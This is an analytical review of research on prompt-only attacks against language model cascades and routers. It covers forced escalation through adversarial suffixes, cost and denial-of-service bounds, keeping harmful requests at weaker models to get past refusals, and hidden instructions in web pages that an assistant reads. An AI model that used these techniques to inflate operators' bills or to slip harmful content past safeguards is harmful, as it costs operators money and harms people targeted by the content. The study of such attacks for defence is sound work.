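# Prompt-only attacks on language model cascades: forced escalation, denial of service and jailbreaks through weaker stages

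## How a cascade decides which model answers

A language model cascade sends each query through a fixed sequence of language models, cheapest first, and stops at the first answer that the system judges good enough. Companies build cascades to save money, since the expensive models run only when the system rejects the cheaper ones' answers. Providers charge by the token (a word or a piece of one). *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) puts the price gap between the cheapest and most expensive models in a single provider's range at a factor of ten to a hundred, although the two often answer easy questions equally well.

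In a prompt-only attack on a cascade, someone who controls only the text of a query tries to disrupt this division of labour. The attacker may want to push queries up to the expensive model, use up capacity that other users share, or keep a harmful request at a weaker model that refuses less reliably. All three depend on the check that accepts or rejects the cheap model's answer.

### One query, two stages

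Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot whether it can exchange a pair of shoes without a receipt. The system sends the question to a small model, the weak stage, which writes an answer. A decision module then reads the question and the answer and gives a score between 0 and 1 that roughly estimates how likely the answer is to be right. The operator has set a threshold, say 0.8. If the score is 0.93, the customer gets the weak model's answer and the strong model never runs. This is called an early exit. If the score is 0.55, the system drops the answer and sends the question to the strong model, which is called an escalation. The system doesn't check the strong model's answer before sending it to the customer, because there is no further model to try.

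The threshold usually comes from a budget. *FORCED DEFERRAL* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a paper on cascades that handle images as well as text, describes the standard procedure. The operator runs the weak model on a calibration set of ordinary queries, ranks its answers by confidence, and sets the threshold so that a chosen fraction falls below it. The threshold then stays fixed. An operator who can afford the strong model for a fifth of the traffic sets the threshold to escalate a fifth of queries, and gets that rate as long as real traffic resembles the calibration set.

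Sun, Chen and Li (2026), in *When Efficiency Backfires*, give the general definition for a cascade of *l* stages:

- The stage models f₁, f₂, …, fₗ stand in rising order of capability and cost. On a query x, stage i produces the answer yᵢ = fᵢ(x).
- The decision modules g₁, …, gₗ₋₁ follow every stage except the last. Each takes both x and yᵢ, and its output is 0 (stop and return yᵢ) or 1 (go on to the next stage). The score and the threshold sit inside gᵢ.
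- The stopping stage τ is the first i at which gᵢ gives 0, or l if every module gives 1.

The cost of a query is the sum over the stages that actually ran:

**Cost(x) = Σ (cost of fᵢ + cost of gᵢ), for i = 1 to τ**

The last stage has no decision module, so the second term is zero there. The cost of a query that reaches stage three includes stages one and two, even though the system discards their answers. A query that stops at stage one never reaches the stronger models.

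### Where the score comes from

Designers have settled on three main ways to compute the score, and they differ in price and in what they pick up.

The most common scorer is a separate small model. Sun and colleagues call this the mainstream design. In *FrugalGPT*, the paper that brought cascades to large language models, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) used DistilBERT, a language model far smaller than any of the models it scored. They trained it to predict whether an answer was correct, using pairs of queries and answers labelled for correctness. Such a scorer costs very little to run, but it needs labelled examples, and Chen and colleagues warn that these should come from the same or a similar distribution as the queries the cascade will receive in use.

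Using the weak model's own confidence takes even less computation. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token as it writes, so the system can read off the probabilities of the tokens it produced. On multiple-choice questions, Liu and colleagues use the probability of the answer token. For longer responses, they use inverse perplexity, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities of all the tokens. For example, a three-token answer with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 scores 0.6. Some systems instead prompt the model to state its confidence in words.

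The remaining signal is agreement. The system asks the weak model the same question several times, with some randomness in the sampling, and escalates if the answers diverge. Liu and colleagues measure agreement by Jaccard similarity (the number of words two answers share, divided by the number that occur in either), averaged over all pairs. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) also compares repeated answers from one small model, adapting an older method that compared answers from an ensemble of models. Taking five samples requires roughly five times as much computation for weak-stage generation on every query, including the easy ones.

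None of these signals measures correctness directly. Elbakoury and colleagues give the example of a small model that extracts a date, an account number and a total from an invoice. An automatic check can confirm that all three fields are present, that the date is possible and that the total is a number, but the account number can still be wrong. The key measure is therefore the false-accept rate, the probability that a wrong answer passes the check.

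They also distinguish calibration from discrimination, which people often confuse. A score is calibrated if, among answers scored 0.9, about 90% are right. It discriminates if it can tell right answers from wrong ones. If a weak model is right 90% of the time and a scorer gives 0.9 to every answer, the scorer is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which queries to send to a stronger model. If the strong model is right 99% of the time, the operator has to send it about 89% of the traffic, chosen more or less at random, to reach 98% accuracy overall, and this removes nearly all the saving.

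A cascade can be more accurate than its best model if its scorer can tell right answers from wrong ones. If two models are each right half the time, independently of each other, and a perfect check escalates exactly the first model's mistakes, the cascade is right 75% of the time. Real checks are imperfect, but the decision module still affects accuracy as well as cost, so an input that misleads it can harm both.

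### Cascades and routers

A router also sends different queries to different models, but it chooses from the query alone, before any model has answered. The chosen model's answer is final. A router therefore avoids generating weak answers that are then discarded, and it avoids the delay of two model calls in a row. But it can't examine an answer before deciding, as a cascade does by calling the weak model on every query.

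People use "cascade" and "router" loosely. Sun and colleagues distinguish them carefully but still list Microsoft's model router among practical deployments of cascades. According to Microsoft's documentation, the software analyses the prompt (with the conversation history and any tool definitions), estimates which model in the pool will do best, and forwards the prompt to that model. It never inspects an answer, so it is a router by the definition above, and evidence about attacks on cascades does not automatically apply to it.

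Other products, such as the open-source tool cascadeflow, combine the two designs. According to its project page, *Agent Runtime Intelligence Layer*, the software first routes a query by classifying its domain (code, mathematics, data and so on) and selecting models to suit. It then works as a cascade, running a small model, checking the answer for length, format, token-level confidence and relevance to the question, and escalating if the answer fails. An attacker has to get past both the choice based on the query and the one based on the answer.

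### What cascades save

Cascades became popular because of a 98% cost saving that Chen and colleagues reported in 2023. This was their largest saving, and it came on a dataset of financial headlines, where the task is to say whether the price of gold is heading up, down, sideways or none of these. In a worked example, they limited the system's budget to a fifth of what GPT-4 alone would have cost. The cascade it learned starts with GPT-J, a small open model, and accepts the answer if the score is above 0.96. Otherwise it calls J1-L, a mid-sized commercial model, and accepts the answer if the score is above 0.37. If both answers are rejected, it calls GPT-4. This cascade cost 80% less than GPT-4 alone and was 1.5% more accurate, partly because a given cheap model is right where GPT-4 is wrong on about 6% of the headlines.

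The 98% figure instead measures how much money a cascade can save while still matching the best single model. On the headlines task, the cost fell from $33.10 to $0.60, a saving of 98.3%. The saving was 73.3% on a legal classification task and 59.2% on reading comprehension. The 98% figure is therefore the best of three results, from a task with four possible answers, at March 2023 prices. The models are long out of date, but most later cascades follow the same design.

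For current products, almost all the savings figures come from the companies that sell or publish those products. Microsoft's August 2025 announcement, *GPT-5 in Azure AI Foundry*, promised savings of "up to 60%" from the model router "with no loss in fidelity", but gave no experiment in support. The router has since expanded, and Microsoft's catalogue entry, *model-router*, lists 43 models from several developers and 28 regions. When Microsoft announced the wider release in the summer of 2026, it still published no accuracy figures and no cost comparison with a single model, according to InfoQ's *Foundry Model Router Expands from Two Regions to 28* (2026). The InfoQ article also points out that Microsoft charges for the router to read the prompt, on top of the chosen model's price. Microsoft's *How to run evals for the model router* (2026) tells developers to check whether they save money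 once they count that charge.

Stott (2026), a Microsoft employee, published a small test in *Optimising AI Costs with Microsoft Foundry Model Router*, sending ten prompts through the router and through GPT-5-nano. Compared with GPT-5-nano, the router saved about 4.5% in its default mode, 4.7% in the mode meant to minimise cost and 14.2% in the mode meant to maximise quality. I would not read much into these figures. Stott warns that results vary from run to run, GPT-5-nano is already a very cheap baseline, and the default-mode bill for all ten prompts was about three cents. It is also odd that the quality mode saved the most.

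Cascadeflow is closer to the systems in the attack literature. Its maker, Lemony.ai, released it as open source on 6 November 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The project page claims savings of 40 to 85%, with 60 to 70% of queries stopping at the small model. It also claims "zero quality loss", although a banner on the same page puts the quality retained at 96% of GPT-5's. These numbers also come from the developer.

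### The cost of an average query

In a two-stage cascade every query pays for the weak stage, and the escalated ones pay for the strong model as well:

**expected cost = weak-stage cost + escalation rate × strong-model cost**

The weak-stage cost here includes the decision module, and the escalation rate is the share of queries that the system passes on to the strong model. In an invented example, the weak stage costs 1 unit per query and the strong model costs 20.

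| Escalation rate | Expected cost per query | Saving against always using the strong model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 90% |
| 10% | 3 | 85% |
| 20% | 5 | 75% |
| 50% | 11 | 45% |
| 95% | 20 | 0% |
| 100% | 21 | −5% |

At a 100% escalation rate, a cascade costs more than using the strong model alone, because the operator pays for a weak answer each time and never uses it. According to Elbakoury and colleagues, a cascade saves money only if the share of answers accepted at the weak stage exceeds the weak-stage cost divided by the strong-model cost, here 1/20, or 5%. This rule holds for two stages, but in longer cascades a stage can fall short of the threshold relative to the next stage and still be worth keeping, since an answer accepted early may save several later calls.

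The formula can also be used to check claims. According to Cascadeflow's page, large models cost 8 to 20 times as much as small ones. If 30 to 40% of queries escalate, the expected saving is between about 48% and 65%. Saving 85% at the widest price gap requires an escalation rate of 10%, well below the typical rate given on the page. The 85% figure may still be correct for easier workloads, but it is a best case.

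Hard queries tend to be long, so the strong-model cost in the formula has to be the average over the queries that escalate, which may be much higher than the average over all traffic. Elbakoury and colleagues give an extreme example in which a router sends only 2% of requests to the expensive model and the price gap is 25-fold. The bill shrinks by a factor of 16.9 if all requests are the same length, but by a factor of only 1.46 if the 2% use a hundred times as many tokens as the rest.

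Operators measure the escalation rate on ordinary traffic, but a user can raise it by wording queries to force escalation. This increases the bill most for cascades that were working well, because they normally escalate few queries. In the table, an operator who planned for 50% escalation and gets 100% pays a little under twice the expected bill, while one who planned for 10% pays seven times the expected bill.

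## What an attacker can do with prompt text alone

A prompt-only attacker can change the text that enters a cascade and nothing else. The models' weights, the decision modules, their thresholds, the training data and the machines that run them all stay as the operator left them. Sun and colleagues also limit how far the text may change. The attacker starts from an ordinary query x and may replace it with any text x′ in a neighbourhood N(x), the set of texts close enough to x to remain plausible. Within that set, the attacker looks for the text that does most for some goal F:

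**maximise F(Φ(x′)) over all x′ in N(x)**

Φ stands for the whole cascade, and F can measure the cost of the query, the error in the answer or anything else the attacker cares about. In their experiments, Sun and colleagues keep the original query and append an adversarial suffix, a fixed-length string that a search procedure selects for its effect on the system. This is a loose reading of "plausible", because the question stays legible but few customers would type the suffix.

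### Poisoning, tampering and flooding

A prompt-only attacker has to find text that works on a system nobody has corrupted. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data first. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a 2026 survey, describes an experiment in which Wan and colleagues added crafted examples to a fine-tuning dataset, so that a trigger phrase in the prompt later produced behaviour they had chosen in advance. The phrase worked only because of those examples.

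The distinction between prompt-only attacks and poisoning is less clear if an operator trains on its own traffic. Elbakoury and colleagues describe how a router's past decisions can become training data for its next version, so that an early misjudgement reinforces itself. They present this as an accident, but an attacker's queries could enter the same logs. Retraining on those logs would then change the weights, and the attack would become poisoning.

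Tampering with the routing policy requires access to the operator's account. In Microsoft's router, for example, the operator chooses the routing mode and the pool of models. Switching the mode to "Quality" makes the router ignore cost on every request, but users can't change this setting with a prompt.

An attacker can flood a service with ordinary requests without any special wording, but the flood takes many requests. In the earlier example with a 10% escalation rate, a forced escalation costs seven times as much as the average query, so an attacker who can make every query escalate adds as much to the bill with 1,000 queries as a flood of 7,000 ordinary ones. A limit on the number of requests therefore catches the flood much sooner.

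### How much the attacker knows

In the white-box setting, which is realistic for open-source systems, the attacker can read everything inside the cascade, including the parameters of the weak models and decision modules. The attacker can then compute how each change to the text affects the decision module's score and choose changes accordingly.

*RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on attacks against routers, adds a grey-box setting, in which the attacker sees the router's score for a query but not how the router computes it. The score is a great help in choosing edits. If queries escalate when the score falls below 0.8 and an edit lowers it from 0.93 to 0.85, the query still doesn't escalate, but the attacker knows the edit brought the score closer to the threshold. An attacker who sees only whether the query escalated can't tell that the edit helped.

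People use "black-box" for several situations. Sun and colleagues let the attacker send queries to the system and see the responses, or reuse text from a substitute system. In *Rerouting LLM Routers*, Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) have the attacker search for a suitable text on a different router, then use it on the target without any trial queries. Zhang and colleagues describe a "box-free" attacker, who has no router to practise on and instead asks a language model to extract the common features of complex queries. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026), by contrast, classifies a search on a substitute model as white-box, because the attacker can see inside the substitute. Black-box success rates from two papers are therefore hard to compare unless both attackers could retry after a failure.

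The same paper calculates the attacker's cost for each approach. A search on the attacker's own machine costs electricity, calculated as running time multiplied by average power and the price of energy. An attacker who probes a paid service pays for the input and output tokens of every trial query. A plain-language prompt that needs no search costs only its own tokens.

### What the system gives away

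A black-box attacker can learn from a trial query only by finding out which path the query took. Some services name the model that answered. *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (Chen, 2026) surveyed eleven routers, cloud platforms and gateways (services that pass requests from applications to models) and found that five routing products return or record the choice of model in a named field. Microsoft's router always discloses it in the response. Amazon's *PromptRouterTrace* documentation lists a field for the ID of the model that ran. This information goes to the developer who calls the service, and a customer using a shop's chatbot sees it only if the shop passes it on. Consumer products sometimes show it to users. The Decoder reported that, after complaints about GPT-5's automatic model choice, OpenAI made ChatGPT show which model had written an answer when the user hovered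 over a button.

A query's price can reveal which model answered it, just as the model's name can. OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many developers' models, charges the standard rate of whichever model its router picks. If a cascade passed on its costs in the same way, a query in the earlier example would cost 1 unit if it stopped early and 21 if it escalated. With a flat monthly fee, the price wouldn't show whether a query had escalated.

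Delay is a noisier sign of escalation. An escalated query tends to take longer because it has to wait for the weak model, the decision module and the strong model in turn. But answer length also affects delay, because language models write one token at a time, and *Time Will Tell* (2024) attributes most of the generation time to this process. A long answer from the weak model can therefore take as long as an escalation that ends in a short answer, so the attacker has to compare answers of similar length or repeat the measurement. Delay can still be a useful signal. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey of attacks that slow down AI systems, describes a method that constructs misleading inputs for a neural network using only its processing time.

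If nothing else reveals which model replied, an attacker can look for clues in the answer itself. A strong model may solve a problem that the weak one reliably gets wrong, and models differ in style. Shafran and colleagues relied on the answers when they tried Martian, a commercial router that didn't name the model it had used. They got identical responses whichever list of models they supplied, and concluded that the router was ignoring the list.

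### Who attacks, and who pays

Some attackers only want better answers than they have paid for, which Shafran and colleagues call arbitrage. An application can charge less per query than the strong model costs directly because it expects to answer most queries with a cheaper model. If the application charges 5 cents and the strong model costs 20, a user who forces escalation gains 15 cents each time, provided that the text added to the prompt doesn't spoil the answer.

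Arbitrage requires a fixed price per query, a flat subscription or a free tier. If the service charges for each model it runs, the user pays for the rejected weak answer as well as the strong model, and would do better to call the strong model directly. Elbakoury and colleagues also warn of customers who want top-quality answers at low-tier prices, but they describe these customers as looking for inputs whose difficulty the router underestimates. Those inputs would go to the small model, so arbitrage needs inputs whose difficulty the router overestimates.

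A saboteur wants to raise someone else's bill or slow the service down, and doesn't need a useful answer. If the saboteur's account is billed per token, the saboteur pays most of the cost, although other users may still have to wait for capacity. A free public chatbot is a much better target because its operator pays for every escalation.

An attacker seeking content that the strong model would refuse to produce wants the cascade to exit early, at a weaker model. An early exit makes the query cheaper for whoever pays, so a spending alarm won't catch the attack. The harm falls on anyone the content is used against and on the operator's reputation.

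The remaining attacker is a third party who writes text that someone else's application will read, such as a web page, an email or a shared document. This attacker isn't billed for the application's use of the models. Shafran and colleagues assume only that the attacker controls part of the prompt, which covers this case. Such text can also reach a router like Microsoft's, whose input includes more than the user's latest message.

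Zhang and colleagues consider a different outsider, a middleman who intercepts a user's query and adds text to it. They use the middleman to explain attacks that lower the quality of answers, since users have no reason to worsen their own answers. The middleman isn't strictly a prompt-only attacker because interception requires access to the connection, even if the added text would work equally well coming from the user.

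The table shows who pays the model costs of each attack. "Operator" means the company that runs the cascade. That company may pay a model provider by the token.

| Attacker | Per-token billing at the rate of the models used | Flat subscription | Free tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| User seeking strong-model answers | The user, who gains nothing | The operator, up to the plan's limits | The operator |
| Saboteur | The saboteur | The operator, up to the plan's limits | The operator |
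| Person seeking refused content | That person, at the weak model's rate | The operator, but less than for an escalation | The operator, but less than for an escalation |
| Third party | The user whose application reads the text | The operator, until the user's allowance runs out | The operator |

Operators can limit forced escalation by assigning a fixed model to each subscription plan. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users on its free and cheap Go plans to a reasoning model in December 2025. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) assign GPT-6 Luna to these users in ordinary chat and GPT-6 Sol to most paying customers. If the plan fixes the model, a free user can't reach a more expensive one by rewording a question. Paid plans often have usage allowances as well. Subscribers to OpenAI's $500-a-month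 plan who choose its fastest service use up their allowance first and then purchased credits, so heavy users pay for their use beyond the allowance.

### Control plane integrity

In January 2025, Shafran and colleagues proposed the name "control plane integrity" for the property that these attacks violate. The control plane, a term they borrowed from networking, is the part of a system that decides which language models run and on what text. It has integrity if nobody can subvert those decisions with adversarial queries.

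Their formal definition starts from a transcript, the list of model calls that a query causes. A router's transcript has a single entry, because only one model answers. In a two-stage cascade, an early exit produces (weak, x) and an escalation produces (weak, x), (strong, x). The operator then sets a policy, a yes-or-no test on the transcripts of a whole batch of queries. For a batch of q queries, a typical policy is

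**(number of queries that reach the strong model) ÷ q ≤ ε**

If ε is 0.1, a batch of 1,000 queries fails when more than 100 are escalated. An attacker breaks the integrity of the control plane by submitting queries that make the batch fail. In the unconstrained version of the attack, the attacker can submit any queries, which is enough for a saboteur. A user seeking arbitrage faces a harder version, called input adaptation, in which the attacker must modify given queries while meeting a further condition, such as keeping the answers close to what they would have been.

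The definition of integrity covers how a query is routed, not whether the answer is correct. An attacker who tricks the weak model into a wrong answer has not violated integrity if the query would have stopped at that model anyway. Added text that sends an easy question to the strong model does violate it, even if the user gets a good answer.

Whether an attack counts as a violation also depends on the policy. A cap on escalations does not stop an attacker who keeps a harmful request at the weak stage, because each request that ends there helps keep the batch under the cap. The operator would need a different test, such as requiring all requests about weapons to reach the strong model. The definition allows this because a policy can depend on the query as well as the model. Shafran and colleagues suggest that steering a query away from the appropriate model could help it get past a content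 filter, but they left the experiment to future work. Their definition covers cascades, but they tested only routers, so their results may not carry over.

### An honest request, a typo and a hidden instruction

A user might ask a chatbot to reason carefully about a tax question, and the request might push the query up to the strong model. The operator then pays the same as for a forced escalation. If enough users do this, the batch fails the policy test, which is based only on transcripts. This still isn't an attack as Shafran and colleagues define it, because the user wants a good answer and isn't trying to misdirect the system. They acknowledge that an account with an unusually high share of strong-model answers may belong to someone with hard questions. Intent matters when the operator decides whether to block that account, but it doesn't change the effect on the budget or on the capacity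 left for other users.

A typo can do the same thing by chance, if it lowers the weak answer's score from 0.81 to 0.79. The mistyped query is in the neighbourhood N(x), but nobody chose it to serve a goal. Sun and colleagues test a suffix of random text for comparison, to separate the effect of the search from the effect of any disturbance at all. Ordinary typos are also less of a problem for the operator than attacks are. The calibration queries contain typos, so the threshold already allows for some, while an attacker can find one disturbance that works and repeat it.

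Harmful requests can also reach a weaker model without anyone manipulating the router. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem et al., 2025) found that routers sent most prompts from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, to the weaker of two models. Chen found a similar pattern in real conversations with RouteLLM, an open-source router, at a setting that sends half of all traffic to the strong model. Requests labelled as harassment or self-harm reached the strong model 19 percentage points less often than other requests of the same length. The analysis was post hoc, and the pattern doesn't hold for every sensitive topic, since sexual requests reached the strong model 10 points more often.

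When a document contains hidden instructions, the attacker and the account holder can be different people. For example, an honest user might ask an assistant to summarise a web page that contains text its author wrote to force an escalation. The author is a prompt-only attacker because the text changes no weights or settings. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* groups a related technique, planting documents in a database that a model consults, with poisoning and backdoor attacks, although the technique involves no training. In a cascade, such a document becomes part of the prompt once the system retrieves it.

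The page's author normally doesn't see the answer, the delay or the bill, so they can't tell whether the text worked or improve it by trial and error, and have to rely on text that worked on some other system. If the operator suspends the account that sent the expensive query, it punishes the victim.

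## Forcing queries up to the expensive model

In a forced escalation, the attacker words a query so that it takes the most expensive path through the cascade. Sun and colleagues define the attack by putting the cost of the query in place of the general goal F:

**maximise Cost(Φ(x′)) over all x′ in N(x)**

In a two-stage cascade, an attacker forces a query up to the expensive model by getting the decision module to reject the weak model's answer. The operator pays the same whether the rejected answer was right or wrong. An attacker can also raise the cost by making answers longer, but that works on single models as well.

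### Rejecting a correct answer

The decision module reads the query as well as the answer, so added text can lower the score even if the weak model's answer doesn't change. In one example that Sun and colleagues give from the dataset of gold headlines, the headline reports that gold fell on low demand. The weak model correctly answered "down" and the module accepted the answer. With an adversarial suffix on the query, the weak model still answered "down", but the module sent the query on to the strong model.

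In another example, the headline reports a rise in the price of gold. Without the suffix, the weak model correctly answered "up". With the suffix, it wrongly answered "none", and the module correctly escalated the query.

An attacker can therefore force escalation by making the module reject a correct answer, or by making the weaker model give a wrong answer that the module rightly rejects. A more accurate module protects only against the first method. It makes the second more reliable, because a perfect module would escalate every wrong answer.

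### What has to change in each signal

If the cascade uses a separate scorer, the attacker has to lower its score for the query-answer pair. A scorer such as DistilBERT is an ordinary text classifier, and researchers were attacking text classifiers long before cascades existed. The attacker's text goes directly into the scorer's input. The scorer was also trained only on ordinary queries, so its output on unusual text is unpredictable.

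If the escalation signal is the probability of the answer token, the attacker only has to lower that probability, not change the answer. Suppose the weak model gives option B a probability of 0.93. If added text lowers this to 0.4 and leaves 0.2 for each of the other three options, the model still answers B, but a cascade with a threshold of 0.8 escalates the query.

Inverse perplexity is harder to lower because it averages over the whole response, so the attacker has to reduce the model's confidence in many tokens. A 50-token answer in which every token has a probability of 0.95 scores 0.95. If one token falls to 0.3, the score is still 0.93, and it takes eight such tokens to bring it below 0.8.

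Jaccard similarity measures agreement between repeated answers by the words they share, so a difference in wording alone can lower it. "No, you need a receipt" and "Exchanges require proof of purchase" have no words in common, so they score 0, although a customer would learn the same thing from both.

When the weak model writes its confidence as part of its output, the attacker needs to make it write a lower figure. The prompt can influence this figure directly because the figure is generated text. Neither Sun and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested this signal.

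### Slowdown attacks on early-exit networks

Researchers first studied forced escalation inside single neural networks. A multi-exit network has small classifiers, called exits, attached to its intermediate layers, and it stops computing at the first exit that is confident enough. This resembles a cascade, except that later layers use the output of earlier ones, while the strong model in a cascade processes the query from the beginning. Running every layer of a multi-exit network therefore takes little more computation than running an ordinary network.

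Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020), in *A Panda?*, attacked multi-exit image classifiers. They measured "efficacy", which is close to 1 if most images leave at an early exit and 0 if none do. They first tried existing attacks, which change an image imperceptibly so that the network misclassifies it. Most of these did not slow the networks down. One cut the accuracy of a ResNet-56 network from 87% to 1% but raised its efficacy from 0.52 to 0.82, because the network was confident in its wrong answers and so stopped earlier.

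Hong and colleagues then changed the goal of the search so that their attack, DeepSloth, pushes the output of every exit towards a uniform distribution, in which each class gets the same probability. No output has lower confidence than this, so the network continues to the last layer. On a network based on VGG-16, efficacy fell from 0.77 to 0.01. Accuracy also fell, from 88% to 13%, as a side effect. When they made the target distribution lean slightly towards the correct class, accuracy stayed at 81% and efficacy was still only 0.02. An attacker can therefore remove almost all early exits while leaving most answers correct.

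One of their experiments closely resembles a two-stage cascade. They split a network between a small device, which ran the layers up to the first exit, and a cloud server, which ran the rest. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the device normally sent 5% of the images to the server. On Tiny ImageNet, which is harder, it sent 67%. The attack raised these shares to 96% and 99.97%. Average delay rose from 0.5 to about 11 milliseconds on CIFAR-10, where the device had been handling nearly all the images itself, but only from 7.4 to about 11 on Tiny ImageNet, where most images already went to the server.

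*BERT Lost Patience Won't Be Robust to Adversarial Slowdown* (Coalson, Ritter and colleagues, 2023) extended the uniform-distribution goal to text. Its attack, WAFFLE, works on multi-exit versions of BERT and a related model, ALBERT. WAFFLE finds the words that most affect the exits' confidence and replaces them with near-synonyms. In one case, changing a single pronoun made a sentence pass all eleven early exits. On a task of judging whether two sentences mean the same, WAFFLE cut the efficacy of DeeBERT, a multi-exit BERT, from 0.35 to 0.09. TextFooler, the ordinary misclassification attack that this version of WAFFLE builds on, cut it only to 0.32.

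Coalson and colleagues' conclusion that existing text attacks don't cause significant slowdown is true of DeeBERT, but less so of PastFuture, an early-exit method that combines the predictions of several exits. Ordinary TextFooler cut PastFuture's efficacy from 0.50 to 0.24 on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Whether a wrong answer leads to extra computation therefore depends on the stopping rule. Most cascades use a separate scorer trained to detect wrong answers, so they may escalate confident mistakes that an early-exit network would accept.

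### Cascades of separate language models

In May 2026, Sun and colleagues tested forced escalation on cascades of complete language models. They took 200 test items from each of nine datasets, which cover classification, question answering, sentence writing, arithmetic and harmful requests. They built 33 cascades, 23 with two stages and 10 with three, and used most of them to test whether a suffix made for one cascade works on another. The detailed white-box results come from three cascades, two with two stages and one with three.

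Sun and colleagues build the white-box suffix by alternating pieces that worsen the weak model's answer with pieces that change the module's decision. The second kind of piece can accidentally repair the spoiled answer, so the search gives priority to candidates that leave that answer unchanged. The attacker also chooses what share of the spoiled answers to escalate to the stronger model, and escalating all of them gives the most expensive version of the attack.

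The largest rise in normalised token cost came on SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about short passages, including some that the passages don't answer. The cascade used Qwen2.5-3B as the weak model, DistilBERT as the scorer and Phi-3.5-MoE as the strong model. The attack raised its escalation rate from 42% to 91% and its normalised token cost from 102.4 to 254.9, an increase of 148.9%. This measure counts each output token as three input tokens, multiplies by model size and divides by query length, so its values are meaningful only relative to each other.

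Time rose less than cost on SQuAD, from 4.61 to 8.18 seconds per question. The largest proportional rise in time was on CommonGen, where the model writes a sentence containing a given set of words. The average time per query there rose from 2.02 seconds normally to 4.22 seconds under attack.

The table shows the results for this cascade. "Random suffix" means that Sun and colleagues appended randomly chosen text without any search. The last column gives the cost of sending every query directly to the strong model.

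| Dataset | Escalation rate, normal → attacked | Normal cost | Cost with random suffix | Cost under attack | Cost of always using the strong model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 42% → 91% | 102.4 | 215.2 | 254.9 | 277.2 |
| AG News (news topics) | 48% → 83.5% | 63.6 | 99.8 | 104.4 | 112.6 |
| CommonGen (sentence writing) | 37% → 88% | 36.8 | 52.4 | 87.6 | 96.1 |
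| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 57.5% → 87% | 54.2 | 69.6 | 84.2 | 92.7 |
| WildJailbreak (harmful requests) | 67% → 91.5% | 24.8 | 29.0 | 37.4 | 40.0 |

Much of the effect seems to come from spoiling the weak model's answers. A suffix aimed only at the weak model raised the SQuAD cost to 242.6, not far below the full attack. With a suffix aimed only at the decision module, the cost was 168.2. Sun and colleagues designed the second suffix to make the module escalate correct answers and accept wrong ones, which harms accuracy more than it raises cost. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that misleading the module is a poor way to raise costs. Their comparison doesn't include a suffix designed only to make the module reject every answer.

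### How much of this is the attack?

The random suffix raised the cost on SQuAD from 102.4 to 215.2. This was 74% of the full attack's increase, and it required no search or knowledge of the system. On AG News, the random suffix produced 89% of the full attack's increase. The cost there was 99.8 with the random suffix and 104.4 with the full attack. This difference is smaller than the variation between repeated runs of the attack, so the search may have added nothing on AG News.

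SQuAD and AG News are the extreme cases. The two-stage white-box experiments give ten results, five from this cascade and five from an older one with GPT-2 as the weak model. The random suffix accounts for 31% to 89% of the rise in cost, with a median of about 40%. The search made the most difference on CommonGen, where random text raised the cost to 52.4 and the attack raised it to 87.6.

A large part of the reported damage is therefore brittleness. The scorer was trained only on clean queries, which is the mismatch that Chen and colleagues warned about. It may also have been right to escalate. If a question ends in meaningless text, something has gone wrong with it, and asking a better model is a reasonable response. For the operator, though, this brittleness is worse than a sophisticated attack would be, because anyone can append random text to a query.

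Random disturbance had a much smaller effect in the image experiments, where Hong and colleagues found that random noise lowered efficacy by about 3% at most. But they kept the noise too faint to see, whereas a string of unrelated words at the end of a question is plainly visible. The comparison therefore doesn't show that text systems are more fragile than image systems under equally large disturbances.

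Sun and colleagues did not compare their suffix with harmless, fluent text of the same length. Such a test would show whether escalation depends on the suffix being nonsense or whether any added text can cause it. If a polite closing sentence also raised the escalation rate, honest customers would trigger unnecessary escalations too.

### The most that forced escalation can add

Forced escalation has an upper limit, which follows from the cost formula. Let *a* be the cost of the weak stage, including the decision module, *b* the cost of the strong model and *r* the escalation rate on ordinary traffic. The average query then costs a + rb. If an attacker makes every query escalate, the average is a + b, and no path through the cascade costs more. The bill can therefore grow by a factor of at most

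**(a + b) ÷ (a + rb)**

This factor is always smaller than 1/r, which can be written with the same denominator as (a/r + b) ÷ (a + rb). Since r is less than 1, a/r is larger than a, which makes this fraction larger than the factor. The factor is close to 1/r when the weak stage is very cheap. A cascade that normally escalates a tenth of its queries therefore always costs less than ten times as much under attack, though it can cost nearly that much if the weak stage is almost free.

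Delay in the split network of Hong and colleagues fits this pattern. The device itself added almost no delay, so the limit on the increase is about 20 times (1/0.05) on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 times (1/0.67) on Tiny ImageNet. Calculated from the paper's rounded delays, the increases are about 22 and 1.5 times.

In the worst case, the cascade costs (a + b) ÷ b, or 1 + a/b, times as much as using the strong model for everything. This is the 5% loss in the earlier example. Forced escalation cancels the saving and adds at most the overhead of the weak stage. A cascade with more stages has more overhead.

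The SQuAD results stay within this limit. The attack raised the cascade's cost by 148.9%, to 254.9 per question, compared with 277.2 for the strong model alone. The cascade's saving fell from 63% to 8%, which makes clear, as the percentage increase does not, that the cost had little further to rise. Across all ten two-stage white-box results, the attacked cost was between 89% and 96% of the strong model's. Some saving remained because between 8.5% and 16.5% of queries still stopped at the weak model.

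However, the 1/r rule fails on the same data. With an escalation rate of 42%, it gives a limit of 2.38 times the normal cost, but the measured cost was 2.49 times normal. The rule fails because it assumes that every question costs the same to run on the strong model. In the normal run, the escalated questions cost at most 102.4 ÷ 0.42, or about 244, on average, while the strong model's average over all questions was 277. The attack therefore added questions that cost more than those the cascade normally escalated.

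An operator can avoid this error by measuring the strong model's average cost over all traffic, adding the weak-stage cost and dividing by the current cost per query. For SQuAD this gives a limit of at least 2.71. If the cascade normally escalates the long, expensive queries, as many do, the true limit is lower than the one from the simple formula. Both formulas hold only if the attack doesn't also make the strong model's answers longer.

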